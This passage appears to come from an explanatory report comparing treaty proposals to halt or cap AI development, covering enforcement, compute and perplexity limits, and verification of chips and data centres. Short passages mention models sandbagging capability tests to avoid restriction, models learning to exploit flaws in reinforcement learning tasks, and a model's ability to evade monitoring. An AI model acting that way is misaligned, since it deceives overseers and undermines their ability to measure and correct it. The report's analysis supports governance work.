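Some precedents relied less on punishment. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Many AI researchers would need new jobs under the agreement, and paying them well might prevent more violations than threatening them.

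### The cost to liberty

The agreement would also affect people who had never broken a law. To check the research ban, governments could interview anyone who had worked on a restricted topic before the ban and track where they worked afterwards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Even then, a scientist who had left China for California might be afraid to answer Chinese officials' questions.

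Scher goes further and considers monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that without good safeguards, people could use these measures for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but think the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and that narrow powers and transparency would limit the harm.

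This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. Pointing to existing surveillance is also a weak defence of new surveillance, since many civil libertarians object to both.

### Countries that stay out or cheat

Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell those countries any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main processor in almost every modern phone and laptop. MIRI argues that the agreement wouldn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back the rest. That is plausible while TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's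 AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. It would become less plausible if a country outside the coalition built its own chip industry.

A member that suspected another of cheating would ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If the Council agreed there had been a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

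If there were credible evidence that any country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If those steps failed, or in an emergency, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging the project's computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

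Most treaties don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they think a clear threat deters better and written rules may prevent abuse. They cite Iran as evidence that countries take such measures, though not as evidence that the measures work. Its nuclear programme has faced UN sanctions, a computer worm that destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025.

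The presumption about illegal training broadens the threat. A developer that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 without permission would exceed the limit about fourfold and would count as trying to build superintelligence, although that model has been in public use since early 2025. The draft requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out an airstrike in that case. But the country that wants to act first judges for itself whether its response meets that standard, and the United States and China can each veto any later finding against themselves.

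The legal basis is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and lawyers have long argued over how much earlier a country may act. Members would promise not to retaliate for measured Protective Actions, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise and might treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war.

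A country could legally leave the agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After that it could still face Protective Actions. In writing these terms, Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. When a reader doubted that any great power would accept the withdrawal terms, a member of the team said he had little confidence in the details but expected that leaders who feared superintelligence would have little reason to leave.

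### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter and in some ways stricter treaty. It has the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but forbids countries to allow the possession or use of larger models, as well as their development. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit, so companies would have to switch off many of the products people now use. The treaty also bans AGI, defined as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which only has to exceed human performance in most domains.

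But this treaty doesn't restrict research. Its members would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limit, and would expect to lower it as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit would have to fall about tenfold every two years. Eventually it would cover small, ordinary models that MIRI's agreement wouldn't restrict.

Miotti's treaty would be easier to start, because it takes effect sixty days after any two countries ratify it, but harder to enforce. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over an agency to check them. They would refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

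A third proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, would cap the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it. Developers would have to pay for any harm caused by systems that combined great autonomy, generality and intelligence, even if the developers had been careful. The riskiest systems would need strong safety guarantees before development, while simpler or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

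The treaty would still allow "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable but doesn't combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a superhuman level. For example, a program better than any chemist at designing molecules would be allowed if people directed it. *Keep the Future Human* claims that such tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. If so, people would lose little from a long halt, but Bostrom's calculations assume that superintelligence could save lives that nothing else would.

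The cap on running AI applies to a whole system of connected models, so a million mediocre agents working as one team would share a single limit. The American and British bills handle this case poorly. The proposal also counts the computing that went into training data written by another AI, so a developer couldn't escape the cap by having a large model teach a small one.

| Activity | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | *Keep the Future Human* |
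|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP | Allowed under monitoring | Forbidden | Allowed within the caps |
| Inventing a much better general training method | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Designing a faster AI chip | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed, with built-in limits |
| Training a very large medical model | Needs special permission | Forbidden above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed within the caps, under lighter rules |
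| Running a huge team of agents as one system | Allowed under monitoring, if the models are legal | Allowed, if the models are legal | Forbidden above the speed limit |

MIRI's agreement best suits someone who wants to keep today's AI and prevent anything stronger, though it would restrict research. The other two would leave scientists much freer, but governments would have to keep lowering their caps to hold AI at the same level.

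### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for the agreement and don't expect governments to adopt it all at once. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about their most dangerous systems every year and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The world would spend the fifth stage solving alignment and preparing society, and would build superintelligence in the sixth.

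They call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the book's website, advised against small steps that let AI research continue, because the situation was already "clearly out-of-hand". A staged approach is more realistic diplomatically, but it allows years of progress before the halt, and the draft argues that each of those years makes a halt harder to verify.

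The articles themselves have unlimited duration and set no conditions for ending the halt. The commentary suggests some:

- researchers have a record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to do the work

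Leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. They could also decide later that the halt need not last for decades.

Some readers object that this is not an exit plan. They favour a controlled build-up, in which developers slowly advance to the most capable AI that people can still confidently control and use it for safety research. They think MIRI's agreement would slow the research that has to succeed before the halt can end, because alignment researchers need capable models to study and to use as assistants. A defender of the draft replied that its governing body could relax the rules once developers made a convincing case for safety, and that people would know better by then what to ask for. The critics answered that the world would then be following the controlled build-up they favour.

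As with the Statement on Superintelligence, much depends on whether researchers can learn enough from weaker models. If they can't, nobody could build up the necessary record during the halt, and the first two conditions may never be met. The draft permits exceptions for safety work, but a researcher who needed a stronger model would have to get the technical body's approval, which either government could veto.

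The voting rules would also make the halt hard to lift. The United States and China would both have to agree, so either could keep it in force after scientists were satisfied. This reassures anyone who fears the halt would end too early, but it gives a country that is behind in AI a reason to keep finding problems.

Another objection is that a thirty-year halt could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when gradual progress would be safer. The defender answered that a coalition strong enough to maintain a halt for that long could also lift it slowly. That doesn't help if the agreement collapses, and one critic who had run war games of similar agreements said they often collapsed.

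The danger of a collapse would depend on the methods and chips available by then. If the research ban had held, a country that broke away would have to start with old methods. But it might have many more chips than it has today, because the draft lets factories keep making them, although the Council can limit yearly production. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

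## Caps on computing power and on measured capability

The two treaty drafts and the American bill limit the number of operations in a training run, because developers can forecast a run's size but not the abilities it will produce. With a given method, a larger run generally produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues think their limits are practical to check because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a leading developer needs thousands of them.

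The computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. A training run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a mediocre chatbot or a model with expert hacking skills, depending on the training method and the data.

### What the limits mean in chips

An H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one H100 performs about 10^21 operations in a month, so dividing a limit on total operations by 10^21 gives roughly the number of H100s that would reach it in a month.

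| Size of run | Rule that uses it | H100s needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti's treaty requires safeguards above this size | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring above this size | 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Both forbid larger runs | 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | The American bill pauses runs of this size or more | 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, California's AI safety law, covers developers of larger models | 100,000 |

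MIRI's draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) is about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) is about 156 million seconds, or five years.

Someone cheating with one unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the threshold for approval in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the prohibited threshold. Repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would take twenty years on the same cluster. The draft also restricts research on training across scattered computers, because someone might try to link many small clusters.

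MIRI's limit is low by current standards. Besides DeepSeek-R1, it would have ruled out gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025 and which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest recent models used far more, but perhaps less than outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). MIRI's limit is therefore at most about a hundred times smaller than most of those training runs.

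A legal limit also needs a definition of an operation. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Under a literal reading of his treaty, very little of a modern training run would count toward the limit. An H100 also does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so someone cheating with 8-bit operations could halve the times above.

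### How better methods weaken a cap

Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* every year. A capped run will then match a larger run of today after log(today's run ÷ cap) ÷ log(*r*) years. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the waiting times are:

| Today's run | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
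| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing a language model needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. That estimate is now dated, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

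The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. It is the better guide to recent progress because it is based on test scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, researchers compare the growth in capability with the growth in training compute and attribute whatever the extra computing can't explain to better software. The result depends on knowing how much computing developers used, which most keep secret. If outsiders overestimated the computing behind recent models, as Anthropic says they did with Claude, they probably attributed too much of the progress to chips and too little to software. The true rate could then be higher than sixfold.

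In September 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure does not belong in the formula, where it would shorten the wait for a match with a 10^26 run to 1.8 years. It measures the cost of having a model answer questions, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their prices. A developer can even lower that cost by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and is cheaper to run.

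A cap may weaken more slowly than these rates imply, because some improvements help much only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, developers held below 10^24 FLOP would gain less from them than the leading companies do, and might never discover some of them.

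Better methods also weaken the limit on unmonitored chips. After Kaplan's disclosure, one commenter called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power, and wondered whether unmonitored chips were already becoming dangerous (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Under MIRI's limit, they aren't yet, because sixteen H100s would need about 500 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But if methods improve threefold a year, in about five and a half years the same chips could match such a run with one year of work. If methods improve sixfold a year, that would take about three and a half years. Another commenter pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing power.

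An agreement can respond by lowering its limits every year, as Miotti proposes, or by restricting research, as MIRI does.

### Whether AI is speeding up the decline

Both of Ho and colleagues' estimates mostly describe a period when people did nearly all the research, and these rates may now be too low. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR measured capabilities, not training efficiency. But if training methods also improved twice as fast, the sixfold gain that used to take a year would take six months. Efficiency would then grow thirty-sixfold a year, and a 10^24 run would match today's 10^26 run in about fifteen months.

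Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 simply because the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, a similar speedup, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the part of this account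 about 2024. It dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April of that year and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up may be a one-time shift to a faster pace, with no reason to expect further acceleration from AI research assistants. But reinforcement learning can't explain a more recent change at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text before any reinforcement learning. They found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs might account for some of that, and better methods for the rest. Whatever the cause, a government that set a cap using the old rates would probably lower it too slowly.

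### Computing that a training cap can miss

A cap that counted only pretraining would leave out reinforcement learning, one of the main sources of recent progress. MIRI's draft avoids this by limiting total training FLOP, and Anthropic has said that its figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. Lawmakers also have to decide whether further training of an existing model starts a new count. If it does, a developer could repeatedly improve a model from before the ban, keeping each round just under the limit.

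Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining. The model spends much of the time generating answers for a program to score, so the chips' activity looks much like it does when they are serving customers. An inspector who sees only how busy the chips are may not be able to tell whether a company is training its model or just running it for customers.

A training cap doesn't limit the computing used to run a model afterward. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if it can write for longer before answering, and a customer can run many copies that check one another's work. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each word fragment. A model with 40 billion weights that trained on 4 trillion fragments would just fit under MIRI's cap. Sixteen H100s, which fit in a small room, could then produce at most 80,000 fragments a second with it, about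 as much text as 40,000 fast typists. Real systems are slower, but even a tenth of that rate would match 4,000 typists. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting the computing used to run AI for this reason.

Anthropic no longer thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is low enough for regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blames that threshold for leaving the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also wants rules to depend partly on what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. The proposed threshold would determine which developers have to follow safety rules, but would not forbid anyone to train a model.

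### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan would still allow it in stages, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would forbid it until the statement's two conditions are met.

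They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next word. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one. Multiplying these gives 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

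Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of what modern AI can do draws on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a huge amount of text. Unlike a compute cap, the measure also detects better pretraining methods, because they lower a model's perplexity even when the training run is no larger, so a developer can't use them to exceed the limit unnoticed.

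overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own scores, which Pachocki published. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and colleagues put the recent decline in log-perplexity at about 0.156 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would have taken nearly three years.

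But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which text-prediction score. Small language models already predict text better than people do, so the score doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability at anything else. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where to set it, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

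### The objections to perplexity

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than another reasoning model, o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed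 nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. If this pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress by half at most, though the remaining speed could plausibly be 35% to 75% of the original. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and researchers into everything else, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

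Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by raising a model's log-perplexity without making the model weaker. A company could alter its model to put half its probability on a nonsense symbol at every step, then ignore that symbol when using the model. This would halve the probability of every real word and add 0.69 to the log-perplexity. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would score 1.39, much worse than GPT-3.5, but would work as well as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable.

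Auditors would easily catch either trick. They would have more trouble with a company that had a plausible technical reason for changing what it trained its models to predict, or for training them on unusual data. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether its score suddenly improves.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A model that earns its score by exploiting a flaw in a task learns to look for flaws. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is his most serious objection, because a limit that made models slightly less capable but much less trustworthy could increase the danger. One possible remedy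 is to limit reinforcement learning as well.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues make the same point. Unused methods would pile up, and if the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without it. Thieves could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

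They still favour the proposal, because some delay is useful and companies could improve a weak standard later. A weak standard is reasonable for a first agreement among companies that want to slow down, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, since a company could build the system MIRI most wants to prevent without crossing the limit.

### Which limit is hardest to cheat

Developers normally benefit from high test scores, so they may exaggerate their models' abilities. Under a cap on measured capability, a developer gains by making its model look weak. The model might also underperform without the developer's involvement if it could detect that a high score would lead people to restrict it.

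| What the limit applies to | How a developer could cheat | When others can check | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | Hide chips, or pass off training as ordinary use | Before and during training | Better methods, and computing in use |
| Perplexity | Make the model predict badly on purpose | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning, and computing in use |
| Test scores after training | Train the model to fail the tests | After training | Abilities that nobody tests |
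| AI's contribution to research | Choose a flattering comparison | Months later, using internal records | Dangers unrelated to AI research |

The number of operations is the hardest measure to fake. Faking it means hiding chips, buildings and a power supply, whereas changing a perplexity score may take only a few lines of code. It is also the easiest for a distrustful outsider to check, because counting chips doesn't require access to a company's models. Perplexity is easier to calculate, but only for someone the company allows to run the test. Scores from different companies also aren't comparable unless everyone uses the same text and corrects for how each model divides it into fragments. A treaty between rivals should therefore start by limiting operations, and lower the limit often enough to keep up with better methods.

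Companies that already let auditors in can use more direct measures of the danger. Kaplan wants them to track loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Manipulating all four measures would be harder than manipulating loss alone, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

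In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit all the computing a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments and reinforcement learning. This would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. The simplest and safest version would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave the company no extra computing for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety and product work, and accept that their rule will sometimes count harmless work as dangerous. To apply these exemptions, an auditor would have to know what the company's chips were doing as well as how many it had.

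## How compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop developing AI on the strength of the other's promise. An agreement between them would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

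- chips at known sites did the work their owners declared
- that work was within the rules
- those chips did no other work on a large scale
- nobody has a large collection of chips at an unknown site

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but find only 30% of hidden sites. Such a government would use a hidden site, so inspectors would catch it about 30% of the time, and better cameras at the known sites wouldn't help.

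Hidden sites are probably the weak point in checking compliance. Scher (June 2026) calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and finds that researchers had given more thought to monitoring known sites than to finding unknown ones.

Much of the technology is also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that physical inspections could begin immediately but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. This is still roughly true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chip-based controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

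### Finding the chips that already exist

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start by requiring each member to register, within 120 days, every cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Governments could find clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They could also offer to buy the chips.

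Public records already give a partial count. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only about 15% of all the chips, but it looked only for large sites, and a government could locate many more.

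They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very high, since a million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The missing chips more likely belong to many small owners, but counting chips can't confirm that. Some have been smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues estimated the number in 2025 at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

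Investigators can also look for the data centres themselves. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, but couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a government was. These figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

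The table lists MIRI's estimates and the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, assuming the same chip speed as the earlier calculations.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard it is to find | When governments could register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Unclear | Day 10 |
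| 100 | 9½ months | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The clusters that could exceed the limit fastest are the easiest to find, which is the best reason to think a census could work. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and MIRI isn't sure that anyone could find one. A looser limit, such as 10^26 FLOP, would be easier to verify because reaching it would take even 10,000 chips ten months. The draft's deadline also looks too short, since under its own timetable governments wouldn't have registered clusters near the 16-chip limit until the second year.

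### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them. The supply chain depends on TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that AI chips need. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher guessed that about three factories made all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record every chip that left those factories.

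Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip through packaging and testing until a monitored data centre installed it. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt all production if tracking failed. They don't consider whether governments would accept the commercial cost, or how the United States and China would check each other's work. China is also building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

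Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. If developers learn to train a model across many small sites, no single building will stand out, but the chips will still have come from the same few factories.

A chip could also help confirm where it is by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only the chip's general location, which owners may prefer to a visit from foreign inspectors. But Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

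Export controls may bring some of this technology into use before any treaty does. The United States already restricts where companies may sell AI chips and needs to know whether buyers comply. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods the government could introduce in about a year to check where a chip is, who is using it and what for. They note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Methods designed to catch smugglers would need strengthening before they could detect violations by a government.

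### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors at a known data centre could already count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras and seals. These checks would show that the chips were still there, but not what they were being used for. Because the draft allows companies to keep running existing models, inspectors would also have to distinguish running a model from training one.

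| Method | How it would work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Training on many chips requires them to exchange large updates, while running a model requires much less traffic | Tests against newer training methods |
| Rerunning declared work | Inspectors repeat random samples of the work and compare the results | Computers that both sides trust, and better tests for false records |
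| Power and network sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the work their owner declared | Suitable devices, perhaps one for every chip |
| Security features inside the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Security that could withstand a hostile government |

Limiting the speed of connections between chips may be the most practical option. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could still answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Companies could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, the method depends on training continuing to need heavy traffic between chips, which is one reason MIRI's draft would restrict research on training across scattered computers.

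At a large site, even a small margin of error in the sensors can leave a lot of computing unaccounted for. Suppose inspectors can account for 97% of what the chips did. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the other 3% is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a month, which is below the draft's limit for one run. At a site with 100,000, it is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month, or three times the limit. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to check work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which takes at least several times 10^24 FLOP. The draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and their methods might miss runs that small.

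Security features inside the chip would give the clearest view. Some chips already have a version, called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model that stayed confidential, but those parties wanted the trial to succeed. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million advanced AI chips would cost about $600 billion.

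The draft's commentary relies on a 2024 estimate that good on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes that governments might secretly try to defeat the monitoring but would face serious consequences if caught. Making enough new chips might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. They knew of no significant progress on on-chip monitoring in the year or so after the estimate appeared.

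An agreement wouldn't have to wait for the missing technology, because inspectors could make up for it with more access. They could work inside the data centre, and the draft would require any chips they couldn't check to stay switched off. For known sites, the main obstacles are therefore the loss of services and the need to let foreign inspectors in. These drawbacks would be greatest at military and intelligence sites. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, which may be necessary to get governments to sign, but a rival would probably be most suspicious of those sites.

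### Checking that research has stopped

Restricted research is harder to check because ideas can't be tracked the way equipment can. Scher lists 28 possible methods for checking it. Governments could adopt several of them quickly, including whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work, and signed statements from several employees of each organisation that it is doing no forbidden research.

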